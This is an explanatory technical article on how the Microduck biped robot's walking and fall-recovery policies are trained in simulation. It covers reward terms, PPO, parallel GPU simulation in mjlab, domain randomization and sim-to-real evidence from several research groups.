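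An even stricter formula would cause a different problem. With a divisor of 0.0025, a robot that shuffles forward at 0.1 metres per second scores practically zero, the same as one that stands still, so the program would get no signal that shuffling is an improvement. With 0.04, the shuffle scores 0.105, about six times as much as standing.

Developers of other robots have dealt with this in several ways. The reward table in osrbot's *Design Notes* gives its largest listed bonus, 6.0, for actual forward motion and another 4.8 for matching the commanded speed, and it includes a penalty for stalling. Rudin and colleagues rewarded ANYmal for keeping its feet in the air longer. When they applied their method to Cassie, a two-legged robot, it did not produce a walking gait until they added a reward for standing on one foot. A two-legged robot has to balance on one leg during part of every step,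 while a four-legged robot can walk without doing so.

HannesVonEssen gave 3 per cent of the simulated robots a command of exactly zero, so that the policy would also learn to stand still when the user lets go of the stick.

A less extreme version of the same problem is walking too slowly. *Microduck flat-walking PPO*, the notes to a policy that a user trained as a personal study, reports ten simulated trials of 8 seconds each without a fall. The policy scored 100 per cent because the success measure counts only falls, but the robot averaged 0.258 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.5. With a divisor of 0.25, this error would still get 79 per cent of the reward for forward speed. The command may also have been too fast. HannesVonEssen gives 0.4 metres per second as the normal walking speed, and RemiFabre's policy for rough ground was trained only on commands up to that speed.

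Because the program adds the terms together, a good score on one can hide a poor score on another. RemiFabre's policy walks forward over obstacles that the standard walk can't get over, but when commanded to turn at 1 radian per second, it turns at only 0.29. Seeed Studio advises owners to watch the score for the main task, since a policy can keep gaining points for smoothness without ever completing the movement. It also warns that if a penalty function already returns a negative number, a negative weight turns it into a bonus, and the program will train the robot to do what the developer wanted to prevent.

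None of these terms describes a gait or specifies how high to lift a foot, how long to make a step, or how far to swing the hips. Under these rules, the program found the waddle for Microduck's body.

### How PPO changes the policy

Microduck's developers use proximal policy optimization, or PPO, to work out from the score which of the 198,000 weights to change. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler alternative to earlier methods that also limited how far a policy could change at once. PPO repeats a cycle, called an iteration, thousands of times. In each iteration, it collects experience, estimates which actions were better than expected, and makes those actions somewhat more likely.

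**Collecting experience.** The program runs the current policy on thousands of simulated robots and records every observation, action and reward. To make the robots try new movements, it adds random variation to each of the network's 14 outputs during training. A knee, for example, sometimes bends a little more or less than the output specifies.

In mjlab's example settings, each robot takes 24 steps per iteration, which is just under half a second of simulated time. Most attempts last longer than that, so when the next iteration starts, the robot carries on from where it was. It goes back to the beginning only when it falls or its allotted time ends.

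**Estimating the advantage.** Half a second is often too short to see whether an action was any good. A foot placed badly may lead to a fall a full second later. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward lies ahead from a given state. Write *V* for this estimate before a step, *V*′ for the estimate after it, and *r* for the reward in between. The surprise in that step is

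*δ* = *r* + 0.99 *V*′ − *V*.

The factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less, so a point earned one second later is worth about 0.6 points now. If the critic's estimate was exactly right, *δ* is zero. A positive *δ* means the step went better than estimated.

The advantage *A* of an action adds up the surprises that followed it, with shrinking weights:

*A* = *δ*₀ + 0.94 *δ*₁ + 0.94² *δ*₂ + …

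The 0.94 is the 0.99 from above multiplied by another setting, 0.95. It gives an action most of the credit for what happens immediately afterwards and less for what happens later, when other actions have also had an effect.

Suppose that a simulated duck is tipping to the left and, by chance, swings its left hip out further than usual. The step earns 0.024 points, which is the walking robot's 1.19 points per second for 0.02 seconds. The foot lands in a good place, and the critic's estimate rises from 2.00 to 2.10. Then

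*δ* = 0.024 + 0.99 × 2.10 − 2.00 = 0.103.

If no further surprises follow, the advantage of swinging the hip out is also 0.103.

Because the critic never has to run on the robot, it can use information that the policy lacks. mjlab lets developers give the two networks different observations, so in the twin the critic could receive the robot's exact speed.

**Updating the policy.** The program then changes the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Too large a change can make the policy worse, because the recorded experience came from the old policy and is little evidence of how a very different one would perform. For example, the network could start swinging the hip all the time because one swing happened to work well.

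PPO handles this with a ratio *ρ*, the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The program adjusts the weights to increase the average, over all recorded steps, of

min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A* ).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearest limit. With the usual *ε* of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If a new set of weights would make the hip swing 1.5 times as likely, the first part of the formula gives 1.5 × 0.103 = 0.155, and the clipped part gives 1.2 × 0.103 = 0.124. The formula takes the smaller value, 0.124, so making the hip swing more than 1.2 times as likely does not increase the result any further.

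The protection does not apply when an adjustment makes a mistake more likely. If the hip swing had been a mistake, with an advantage of −0.103, and an adjustment had made it 1.5 times as likely, the formula would keep the full penalty of −0.155. The program could then use the same experience to make the swing less likely again.

A ratio of 1.2 allows a fairly small shift. If the policy's central value for one joint is 0.10 radians, with a typical variation of 0.1, and the action with the good result was 0.20, then moving the central value to 0.12 already makes that action 1.2 times as likely. So this one piece of experience can shift the joint's target by about one degree before the incentive disappears. The ratios multiply across 14 joints, which often makes the allowed shift in each joint even smaller.

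In mjlab's example, the program divides the experience into four parts and goes through all of them five times, making 20 small adjustments to the policy. It measures how much the policy has changed and makes smaller adjustments if the change is too large. Then it discards the experience, collects more with the new policy, and repeats the process.

Schulman and colleagues tested how much the clipping matters on seven simulated tasks in MuJoCo, including a hopper and a two-legged walker. They ran each version of the algorithm three times on every task and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With *ε* at 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. The same formula without clipping averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy. One task, a running two-legged figure called the half cheetah, caused most of the drop. Setting *ε* to 0.1 and 0.3 gave averages of 0.76 and 0.70,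 so the exact setting matters much less than having a limit.

A simulated attempt at walking can end because the robot falls or because time runs out. If the training program treats both endings as falls, it records no further reward for a robot that was still upright at the time limit. For such a robot, Rudin and colleagues added the critic's estimate of the reward it would have earned had the attempt continued, which raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. mjlab also passes on the distinction between falls and time limits.

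### Why 4,096 robots practise at once

PPO discards its experience after every iteration, so it needs a lot of experience. The mjlab framework generates it by simulating thousands of robots on one graphics processor. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, January 2026) describes the framework, which combines three pieces of software. MuJoCo Warp, from Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA, calculates the physics. mjlab itself handles commands, observations and rewards. The PPO code comes from a robotics research library that *RSL-RL* (2025) describes as optimized for training entirely on graphics processors.

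A graphics processor is good at doing the same arithmetic on many sets of numbers at once. MuJoCo Warp therefore stores the positions and speeds of all the simulated robots together and advances every robot by one time step in the same operation. The robots share one description of the body, except for properties that the developer wants to vary. Each robot has its own world, so they do not collide.

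Simulating only one robot this way would have little benefit. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the Warp version is designed to maximize the total number of steps per second, while the ordinary version is designed to finish a single step quickly.

Running the physics and the neural network on the same processor also saves time. In older setups, the physics ran on the main processor and the neural network on the graphics processor, so the program had to copy data between them at every step. Rudin and colleagues cite measurements in which this copying took up to 50 times as long as the calculation on the graphics processor. mjlab avoids the copying by letting the physics and the neural network read the same memory.

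For each of the policy's decisions, mjlab goes through a fixed sequence:

1. It passes the 14 actions to the simulated servos.
2. It advances the physics to the moment of the next decision.
3. It checks which robots have fallen or run out of time.
4. It calculates the rewards.
5. It puts the robots that have finished back at their starting positions.
6. It issues new commands where they are due, and applies any pushes.
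7. It assembles the next set of observations.

Adding robots helps only up to a point. Rudin and colleagues varied the number from 128 to 16,384 while keeping the total amount of experience per iteration the same. Training time fell almost in proportion up to about 4,000 robots, then fell more slowly. With too many robots, the quality of the policy dropped sharply, because each one contributed too few consecutive steps to connect an action with its results. With very few robots, quality also declined, but slowly, probably because many consecutive steps from one robot resemble each other. For their task, 2,048 to 4,096 robots gave the best compromise.

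Rudin, Hoeller and their colleagues trained their final policy with 4,096 robots taking 24 steps each, or 98,304 decisions per iteration. mjlab's example uses the same number of steps, clipping limit and number of passes because Rudin and Hoeller also helped develop the RSL-RL library. Microduck users have mostly kept to 4,096 robots too, but those without a large graphics card can choose a smaller number.

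The experiments used ANYmal and a different simulator, so the best number may differ somewhat for a small two-legged robot with loose gears. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison for Microduck.

### From random weights to a usable gait

At the start of a run, thousands of ducks stand in roughly the HOME pose, twitch and fall over. Seeed Studio's *Deploy the Microduck RL Environment on Jetson* lists what the program reports after every iteration, including each reward term, the average length of an attempt and how the attempts ended. The average length would normally rise early, because a duck that stays upright collects more of every other reward. Learning to stay upright while stepping, and then to step at the commanded speed, takes longer.

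Pollen reports a usable gait after one to two hours of training. Duck Together's *MicroDuck RL* describes an independent run in which learning to walk on flat ground took 6,000 iterations with 4,096 robots, or about 1 hour 59 minutes on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

Converting this into practice time requires the number of steps per iteration. Assuming 24, as in mjlab's example and the ANYmal run, the calculation is

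4,096 × 6,000 × 24 = 589,824,000 decisions.

At 50 decisions per second, this comes to about 11.8 million seconds, or 137 days of continuous practice. With 48 steps, it would be twice as long. The simulation ran about 1,650 times faster than real time, at around 83,000 decisions per second. A real Microduck would need more than 3,200 battery charges to practise for as long, and someone would have to pick it up when it fell.

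Each simulated robot walked, stumbled and restarted for only 48 minutes in total, less than one battery charge lasts. The policy still improved a lot because all 4,096 robots used the same weights, so one robot's accident changed the behaviour of all the others about a second later.

At the end of the run, the average attempt lasted 920 steps, or 18.4 seconds. If the time limit was 20 seconds, as it was for ANYmal, most of the robots reached it without falling. Duck Together still calls the result an intermediate baseline. The robot stands and walks steadily, but when walking straight it matches the commanded speed less closely than it does with Pollen's official walk.

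ANYmal learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on an RTX A6000, an older professional graphics card. Microduck probably takes longer to train partly because balancing on two legs is harder than on four, and because its detailed servo model adds calculations to every time step.

Other users have trained the standard walk for less time. The policy that reached only half its commanded speed had 4,000 iterations, which would be 91 days of simulated practice. neil-jo, in *walk*, used the same number of robots and iterations on computers rented from Hugging Face. The evidence does not settle whether the shorter training caused the slow walk. RemiFabre trained a policy for rough ground from random weights in only 3,300 iterations, and it fell less often on that ground than the official walk did. That run used a different reward and a series of increasingly difficult surfaces, which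 may have mattered more than the number of iterations.

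## How training allows for errors in the twin

A policy that walks for 20 simulated seconds without falling may still fall almost at once on a real desk, because PPO also reinforces movements that rely on the twin's errors. The errors that cause these falls make walking easier than it really is, for example by having the simulated motors respond too quickly. Errors that make walking harder mostly just slow down training.

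### A command that arrives late

The simplest simulation has no delay between a command and its effect. A real robot needs time to send sensor readings to the processor, run the policy, and send the new target angles along a cable to the servos. Suppose this takes one control step, or 20 milliseconds, and the twin leaves out this delay.

Partway through a stride, with one foot in the air, a bump leaves the robot leaning 4 degrees too far to the left. Every 20 milliseconds, the policy observes the lean *x* and moves the hips to remove a share *k* of it. In the twin,

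next *x* = *x* − *k* × *x*.

On the real robot, the correction that takes effect now comes from the previous observation, so

next *x* = *x* − *k* × (*x* one step earlier).

The table follows the lean in degrees, with negative numbers for a lean to the right.

| Time after the bump | Full correction (*k* = 1), no delay | Full correction, one step late | Half correction (*k* = 0.5), no delay | Half correction, one step late |
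|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 ms | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 ms | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 ms | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80 ms | 0 | −4 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 100 ms | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | −1 |
| 120 ms | 0 | 4 | 0.06 | −0.5 |

In the twin, the best policy removes the whole lean with one command. On the real robot, that command takes effect late, so the same policy still observes 4 degrees of lean and repeats the correction. The second correction tips the robot 4 degrees to the right. The robot then rocks from side to side every 120 milliseconds, almost three times per third-of-a-second stride, and never settles. A policy that removes half the lean each time is slower in the twin, but it steadies both the twin and the real robot.

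The example leaves out gravity, which makes a lean grow while the robot waits. If the body behaves like a weight on top of a stick of length *h*, a lean that is already growing increases by a factor of exp(*t*√(*g*/*h*)) in time *t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If Microduck's centre of mass is 15 cm above the floor, its lean grows by about 18 per cent in 20 milliseconds. The lean of a humanoid with its centre of mass 1 metre up grows by about 6 per cent in the same time, so a small robot can tolerate less delay.

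Asimov, an open-source humanoid from the robotics developer Menlo, had a problem of this kind. According to Menlo's *Deep Dive*, the robot vibrated when it started up, although its motor controllers worked properly. The simulated motors had too little damping, so they swung past their targets and back, and the policy had learned to move the same way. On the real robot, each overshoot triggered a larger correction. Menlo found that joint readings also arrived late and in the wrong order, which made the vibration worse because the policy was correcting positions that the legs had already left. The vibration stopped only when the developers fixed both faults.

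### What Microduck's training varies

No developer can measure every property of a robot exactly, and some properties change during use. Domain randomization deals with this by varying the simulation's physical properties during training, so that a policy has to work on many slightly different twins. An early example is *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), in which Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues used this method to train a policy for pushing a puck with a robot arm. The policy performed about as well on a real arm as in simulation.

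In mjlab, the developer chooses which property to vary, the range of values and when to draw a new one. The example in mjlab's *Domain Randomization* gives the feet a new friction value at the start of every attempt. With 4,096 simulated robots, each PPO update can use experience from thousands of different levels of grip.

HannesVonEssen lists the settings that a running policy kept from Microduck's walking recipe. They include the following:

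| Property | Setting in training | Reason it differs on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 6.5 to 8.2 V | The battery runs down |
| Voltage sag | Grows with the load | The motors share a battery and cables |
| Command delay | 3 to 6 physics steps | Software and communication take time |
| Joint friction | ±10 per cent | No two servos are identical |
| Friction under the feet | 0.7 to 1.3 | Floors differ |
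| Mass and inertia of the trunk | ±5 per cent | The model's weights are not exact |
| Zero point of the joint sensors | ±0.015 radians (0.9 degrees) | Small errors in assembly or calibration |
| Alignment of the motion sensor | Up to 6 degrees off | The sensor may sit slightly crooked |

Battery voltage affects every movement. With the other constants from the earlier knee example, a knee at rest 0.2 radians from its target receives 0.18 Nm of torque at 6.5 volts and 0.22 Nm at 8.2 volts, about a quarter more. A policy trained only at full charge might walk well at first, then drag its feet as the battery emptied. The policy receives no battery reading, but it can detect from a joint's angle and its own previous action that the joint is lagging behind its target, and command a larger angle.

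Voltage sag is much quicker and depends on what the robot is doing. It is greatest when many joints push hard at once, as they might when the robot catches itself after a shove. With the shared resistance of 0.1 ohms assumed earlier, ten stalled servos would lower the voltage by about 1.5 volts, so the motors would be weakest when the robot most needed them. In a twin that simulates sag, the robot falls more often if its policy depends on full strength from every joint at once, so training favours movements that leave some torque in reserve.

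Command delay ranges from 15 to 30 milliseconds if the recipe uses mjlab's default time step of 5 milliseconds. The recipe also delays the motion sensor's reading by up to one step and the joint speeds by one control step. The policy learns to make smaller corrections, as in the table of leans. It can also use its previous action, which may not have taken effect yet.

Friction varies in two places. Inside a joint, it changes how far from its target the servo stops, so the policy has to balance despite that error. Under the feet, the friction coefficient sets how much sideways force a sole can withstand before it slips. An 800 g robot standing on one foot presses down with a force of 7.8 newtons. Its foot slips at a sideways push of 5.5 newtons when the coefficient is 0.7, and at 10.2 newtons when it is 1.3.

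The robot's foot slides on a slippery floor as it pushes off, and a dragging foot can catch on a high-grip floor and trip it. A policy that walks on both has to limit its sideways push and lift its feet clear. This tolerance is not reliable beyond the training range. When HannesVonEssen tested the running policy with friction values up to 1.8 and random pushes, 17 of 512 simulated robots fell, compared with 6 of 512 in the same test with normal friction.

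### The cost of a wide range

Domain randomization trains a single policy to do well on average across all the simulated robots. If the policy cannot distinguish between the robots, it has to choose actions that are safe on most of them, which are rarely the fastest actions for any one robot.

The leaning robot shows how quickly a policy must become more cautious as the delays it is trained for get longer. With a delay of one control step, the rocking dies out only if the policy removes less than 100 per cent of the lean with each correction. The limit falls to 62 per cent with two steps of delay and 45 per cent with three. If a developer trains for delays of up to three steps and the real robot has none, even a policy at the 45 per cent limit leaves a sixth of the lean after three corrections, when a single full correction could have removed it all. A walking policy trained for such delays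 might take shorter, slower steps to allow time to recover.

A known delay impairs control much less than an uncertain one. If the delay is always exactly one step, the policy can subtract the correction it has already commanded and correct only what remains, which brings the robot upright after two steps. If the delay might be one step or three, the policy cannot determine which of its earlier commands have taken effect. Measuring the delay precisely therefore allows faster movement and a safer transfer.

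Too much variation can also disrupt training. Menlo's *Domain Randomization* explains that the Asimov team kept body mass fixed at first because varying it broadly made early training less stable. *Tutorial 4*, a guide on Menlo's forum, warns that too wide a range can create unrealistic physics and hinder the policy's learning.

One solution is to introduce the variation gradually. To find a fast gait for Microduck, HannesVonEssen first trained the policy without pushes and with several other constraints relaxed. Once the policy had learned to run, HannesVonEssen reintroduced pushes in three stages, at 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10 metres per second, along with larger shifts in the trunk's and head's centres of mass.

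### Better models or more variation

A developer who suspects an error in the twin can measure the real robot and correct the model, or train the policy to tolerate a range of values. Pollen's developers emphasize measuring the motors, and say motor accuracy accounts for most of the sim-to-real gap at Microduck's scale.

Menlo came to a similar view with the much larger Asimov. Menlo's *Reward Design* says changing the reward alone did not solve transfer. The robot walked only after the developers had brought the motor model, the timing and the policy's observations closer to the hardware. Menlo therefore advises developers to vary the properties they know to vary during training, but not those they have already measured accurately enough. It based Asimov's delay ranges on the measured timing of the robot's electronics.

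Menlo's *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026) uses a specific kind of noise, random delays in the motors' replies. Menlo ran the Asimov robot's real control software against simulated motors and delayed each reply by 0.4 to 2 milliseconds, whereas the motor's data sheet lists a constant 0.4. These tests expose faults that appear when a message arrives late, which varying the floor friction would not reveal. Menlo supports the method with videos of Asimov walking and recovering from pushes, and with graphs of its joint angles. Without a comparison against the same policy and software before the change, these results don't show how much the method helped.

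Two experiments compare the strategies more directly. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays Klask, a table game in which each player moves a striker with a magnet under the board. Their first policies, trained with ideal motors and domain randomization, failed immediately on the real robot because it could not carry out their commands. The team then recorded the real motors for about 12.5 minutes and trained a neural network to predict their speed. Policies trained with this motor model worked on the real robot even without domain randomization.

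The result is strong evidence against using domain randomization to compensate for an unrealistic motor model, but weaker evidence against domain randomization in general, because a Klask board is always level and its surface doesn't change, whereas Microduck may walk from a wooden floor onto a rug with a half-empty battery. The experiment also used large brushless motors with no gearbox, so it does not show how much a better motor model would help a robot with small plastic gears.

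*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to Microduck's problem because it deals with static friction, which held the resting knee short of its target in the earlier example. The study compared ordinary domain randomization without static friction, a neural network that imitated the motor, and domain randomization that included static friction. The last method performed best overall in tests in simulation and on real hardware. All three policies used a technique that lets a robot adapt to its conditions as it moves, so the ranking may differ for a simpler policy like Microduck's.

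Both experiments are consistent with the explanation that domain randomization can only change the numbers in equations the model already contains. Varying the stiffness of an ideal servo makes it softer or firmer but never makes it stick like a real gearbox. Once the model includes sticking, training can vary its strength, and the policy can learn to handle servos that differ from the one on the test bench. Randomization is still needed even with more accurate measurements, because battery charge and floor grip vary.

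Microduck's recipe combines the two strategies. BAM supplies the equations for the motor, including voltage and friction, and training then varies friction by only 10 per cent around the measured values. NVIDIA's *Training Tips* also recommends getting the robot model right before starting reinforcement learning, because otherwise the policy will learn skills that fail on hardware. This makes Pollen's emphasis on motors plausible. Its claim that motors account for most of the gap is harder to assess, since nobody appears to have trained the same Microduck skill with and without each part of the recipe and compared the results on real robots.

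### The evidence that Pollen's policies transfer

The launch films support Pollen's slogan "sim2real that works" if it means that a policy trained in the twin can control the real robot. Besides the side-by-side clip, they show real Microducks carrying an object and standing up as a group. A company spokesperson told Popular Science that all the actions in the promotional videos were already programmed and would be available when the robot shipped.

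The films do not show how often the transfer works. As of about 10 September 2026, two weeks after the launch, Pollen appears to have published no success rates, fall counts or tracking errors (differences between the speed a user commands and the speed the robot reaches) from real Microducks. The launch post says later posts will give more technical detail. Hugging Face's note on the policy files identifies the training runs behind the shipped skills, and several of the original file names begin with "BEST", but the note gives no performance figures and does not explain how the developers chose between runs. Buyers could not yet report results of their own because they were still waiting for their robots.

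RemiFabre's fall count for the shipped walk on rough ground comes from simulation. The real robot could fall more often or less often, depending on how well the twin reproduces the contact between its small feet and uneven ground.

Other developers who use MuJoCo have published the kind of measurement that Microduck lacks. Zakka's thesis reports 35 trials in which a real robot arm had to turn an object, with confidence intervals to show how uncertain the average is. A similar test would take little effort for Microduck. If a Microduck walked across a room 20 times without falling, Pollen could say with 95 per cent confidence that it falls on fewer than about 14 per cent of such walks. A hundred walks without a fall would lower that limit to about 3 per cent.

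## Falling and getting back up

A Microduck will sometimes catch a foot on a rug and fall, even with a policy that transfers well. To be "ready to fall", as the slogan says, the robot must survive the landing and stand up again. Its small size makes surviving much easier. A policy has to learn to stand up, which requires a different reward, different starting positions and a more complete simulated body than walking does.

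### The energy of a fall

When a robot topples, its centre of mass drops, and the robot and the floor have to absorb the energy this releases:

energy = mass × *g* × drop,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The table compares Microduck with a humanoid as heavy as the Unitree G1 that Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, trained to stand up. Their G1 weighs 35 kg and is 1.32 m tall. The two drops are assumptions, each a little under half of the robot's height.

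| | Microduck | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.78 kg | 35 kg |
| Assumed drop of the centre of mass | 0.12 m | 0.6 m |
| Energy of the fall | 0.9 J | 206 J |
| Energy per kilogram of robot | 1.2 J | 5.9 J |
| Speed after falling that far | 1.5 m/s | 3.4 m/s |
| Average force if the landing takes 5 mm | 184 N | 41,200 N |

The falling Microduck releases as much energy as a 1 kg bag of sugar dropped 9 cm. The bag would have to drop 21 m to match the humanoid.

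The energy released in a fall grows with the fourth power of a robot's size if its proportions and materials stay the same. Doubling every length makes the mass eight times as large and doubles the drop, so a fall releases 16 times as much energy. The humanoid has 45 times Microduck's mass and drops five times as far, so its fall releases about 224 times as much energy.

That ratio exaggerates how much safer the small robot is from damage, because the humanoid also has more material to absorb the energy. The humanoid's fall is about five times as severe per kilogram. But the total energy matters more for a child or a glass table in the way.

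Microduck can still break. A landing on one leg can force a servo's small plastic gears to turn backwards against the motor. Pollen Robotics sells a developer pack with three spare motors, which suggests it expects some to need replacing. The company appears to have published no drop tests.

Small robots also fall faster. In the earlier model of a weight on a stick, a lean grows tenfold in about 0.28 seconds if the centre of mass is 15 cm above the floor. At 70 cm, it takes 0.62 seconds. Microduck's policy therefore has time for about 14 decisions to catch the fall or prepare for the landing, compared with 31 on the larger robot.

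### Learning to stand up

In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) first applied the usual training methods for walking to a G1 lying on the floor, and found them inadequate. Walking repeats a pattern of left and right steps, but to get up, the program has to discover the order in which hands, knees and feet should touch the ground. The reward also gives less guidance, because a robot on the floor may have to tilt its torso down for seconds before it can rise, whereas a walking robot gets useful feedback within a few tens of simulation steps.

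Training for recovery starts on the floor, with the robot face down, face up or sitting. Microduck's observation is different in each position. The three gravity numbers are 1, 0 and 0 when the robot is face down, and −1, 0 and 0 when it is face up. Sitting upright gives the same gravity numbers as standing, but the joint angles differ.

A policy needs to practise from many versions of each position, because a real fall rarely leaves the legs neatly arranged. To generate lying poses, He and colleagues gave the simulated G1 random joint angles, dropped it from half a metre and let it settle for 10 seconds. In simulated tests from new poses, a policy trained on 10,000 face-up poses got up 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a policy trained on a single pose.

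The reward has to cover both rising and staying up. If it only paid for an upright trunk, a Microduck could collect the full amount by sitting. Paying for height as well would solve that problem, but the robot might leap up and topple over again. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the movement by the height of the robot's base: righting the body below 0.45 m, rising up to 0.65 m, and standing above that. Rewards for holding still apply only in the standing stage. Two of them are

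10 × exp(−2*ω*²) and 10 × exp(−5*v*²),

where *ω* is how fast the body tips, in radians per second, and *v* is its horizontal speed in metres per second. A robot standing perfectly still scores 20. One that tips at 1 radian per second while drifting at 0.5 metres per second scores only 4.2. For Microduck, the second formula would be too lenient, just as the standard walking formula was. At 0.1 metres per second, a quarter of its normal walking speed, it would lose only 5 per cent of that reward.

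The timing of rewards also affects what a robot learns. *Arm Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery*, by the robotics developer articuno144, describes a robot trained with time-based rewards that rested on the ground and stood up only at the last minute. If standing is rewarded only near the end of an attempt, getting up early takes effort and adds no reward.

A well-designed reward doesn't help if the robot never makes the movement that earns it. A G1 moving at random on the floor will almost never stand up. Huang and colleagues gave it a simulated upward pull of 200 newtons, about 58 per cent of its weight, which acted only once its trunk was nearly vertical. Each time the robot finished an attempt with its head high enough, the program reduced the pull by 20 newtons, until the robot had to stand without help. Without this pull, it never learned to get up from flat ground. For a 0.78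 kg Microduck, the same share of its weight would be about 4.5 newtons.

They also trained four critics, one each for the main task, the style of movement, smoothness and effort, and behaviour after standing up. With a single critic for the same rewards, the robot never succeeded.

He and colleagues trained in two stages instead. The first policy had few limits on speed or force and learned to get up in under a second, but the movement was too violent for a real robot. The team slowed it eightfold and trained a second policy to imitate it smoothly, from varied poses and on varied ground. Training failed when they applied all the requirements in one stage.

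### Contacts for the whole body

A walking simulation usually needs accurate contact shapes only for the feet, because each attempt ends when the robot falls. With such a model, a fallen Microduck's head and trunk would pass through the floor. To simulate getting up, the model needs contact shapes on every part that might touch the ground or push against it, including the head, because Microduck has no arms to push with.

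Each simulation step takes more computation when the whole body can make contact, not just the feet. For walking, with one collision shape per foot, the simulator checks three possible contacts: each foot with the floor, and the feet with each other. Microduck's 14 joints connect 15 rigid parts. If each part had one shape, there would be 15 possible contacts with the floor and 91 between parts that are not direct neighbours, or 106 in all. A developer can exclude pairs that can never touch, but many more remain than for walking.

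An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that this detail is worth including. They trained their second-stage policy with simplified contact shapes, then tested it in a simulation with the full shapes. The simulated robot got up from its back in 94 per cent of trials, almost as often as with the policy trained on the full shapes. On the real G1, the policy trained with simplified shapes failed all five trials on simple flat ground. Five trials is a small sample, but a policy that worked half the time would fail all five only about 3 per cent of the time. The team attributed the failures to a mismatch between the contacts the policy was trained on and those that happened.

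The simulator's time step seems to matter less. They used steps of 1 millisecond to capture the many contacts, but Huang and colleagues' policy transferred well with steps of 5 milliseconds, mjlab's default.

### Success rates on real robots

According to figures that He and colleagues cite, robots fell in 26 of 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, and needed human help in 25 of those cases. More recent policies do much better in tests on real G1 robots.

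| Work | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Getting up from the back | 78.3% |
| He and colleagues | The same, with the manufacturer's own controller | 41.7% |
| He and colleagues | Rolling from front to back | 98.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Standing up | 20 of 20 |
| Huang and colleagues | The same, without a method that smooths the actions | 11 of 20 |

The two teams ran different tests, so the results do not show which method is better. Huang and colleagues ran five trials each on flat ground, from a platform, against a wall and on a slope, and these twenty trials are too few to rule out occasional failures. The tests by He and colleagues were on concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow, where their robot sometimes slipped.

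In Huang and colleagues' tests, the real robot's knees and hips moved at noticeably different speeds than in simulation. The team suspected errors in the simulated torque and called for better motor models. Microduck's training already uses a detailed motor model.

The success rates themselves do not apply to Microduck. A G1 can push itself up with its arms, although He and colleagues' policy relied more on the stronger leg motors than the manufacturer's controller did. Microduck can push only with its legs, neck and head, but it is also far lighter.

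### One policy or two

Seeed Studio's *Train and Run Official Microduck Motions* lists two training tasks for recovery. One trains a policy only to stand up from the floor. The other, called VelStand, trains a single policy to walk and recover from falls.

A separate stand-up policy has a simpler task, and a developer can improve it without changing the walk. But other software has to detect the fall, start the right policy, and return control to the walking policy when the robot is in a pose that policy can handle. B-Human, a RoboCup team, uses a fast and a slow stand-up policy and stops a fast attempt after at most 3 seconds. The team warns that the fast policy can fail in a pile of robots, and the robot may then fall on its head. Owners who play football with several Microducks could have the same problem.

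A single policy needs no handover and can respond to a stumble before the robot falls. But it has to learn very different movements with the same weights, and learning one movement can interfere with another. Huang and colleagues did not include walking in their training, but they still got worse results when they trained face-up and face-down starts together.

Combining the tasks also changes how much reward the robot loses when it falls. In the earlier walking example, the robot earned 1.14 points per second. With the discount of 0.99 per step, its future walking is worth about 2.3 points. A fall that ends the attempt loses all of this. If the robot can get up in two seconds, earning nothing during that time, it loses only about 1.4 points. Training then discourages falling less strongly, unless the developer adds a penalty.

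Several research teams made single policies work on larger robots in 2026. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, trained a G1 using three short reference recordings of movement. During training, extra networks called discriminators scored how closely the robot's movements resembled the recordings. One discriminator handled recovery, another handled walking and running, and the robot's tilt determined which one applied. (The abstract gives the switching angle as about 37 degrees, but the formula beside that figure works out to 66.) The finished policy needs no such switch. On the real robot, it runs 50 times a second from one ONNX file, as Microduck's policies do, and the robot got up from both its front and its back.

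*ReLoco* (2026) also uses separate scoring for walking and recovery during training. Its policy got up in 96.8 per cent of tests, and it recovered and resumed the commanded movement in 97.0 per cent of tests with pushes. The team also demonstrated walking, running and recovery on a real 64.5 kg humanoid. *UniReLo* (2026) extends the approach to varied terrain and sets a stricter standard for recovery, requiring the robot to end up in a state from which it can continue carrying out commands. That standard suits Microduck because standing up is of little use if the robot falls again at its first step.

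These results suggest that a single policy is practical and that interference is manageable if training scores each kind of movement separately. None of them comes from a robot of Microduck's size, for which a separate policy might work just as well.

The walking policy shipped with Microduck probably also handles getting back up. Hugging Face's list of policy files gives the main walking file's role as "walking / velstand" and includes no file just for getting up from the floor. However, the label could mean only that either a walking policy or a velstand policy fits that slot.

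### Softening the landing

A robot can also learn to fall in a way that does less damage. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) at Disney Research trained a two-legged robot with arms, 0.84 m tall and weighing 16.2 kg, to land softly in a pose the user chooses. A robot can then start getting up from a convenient position.

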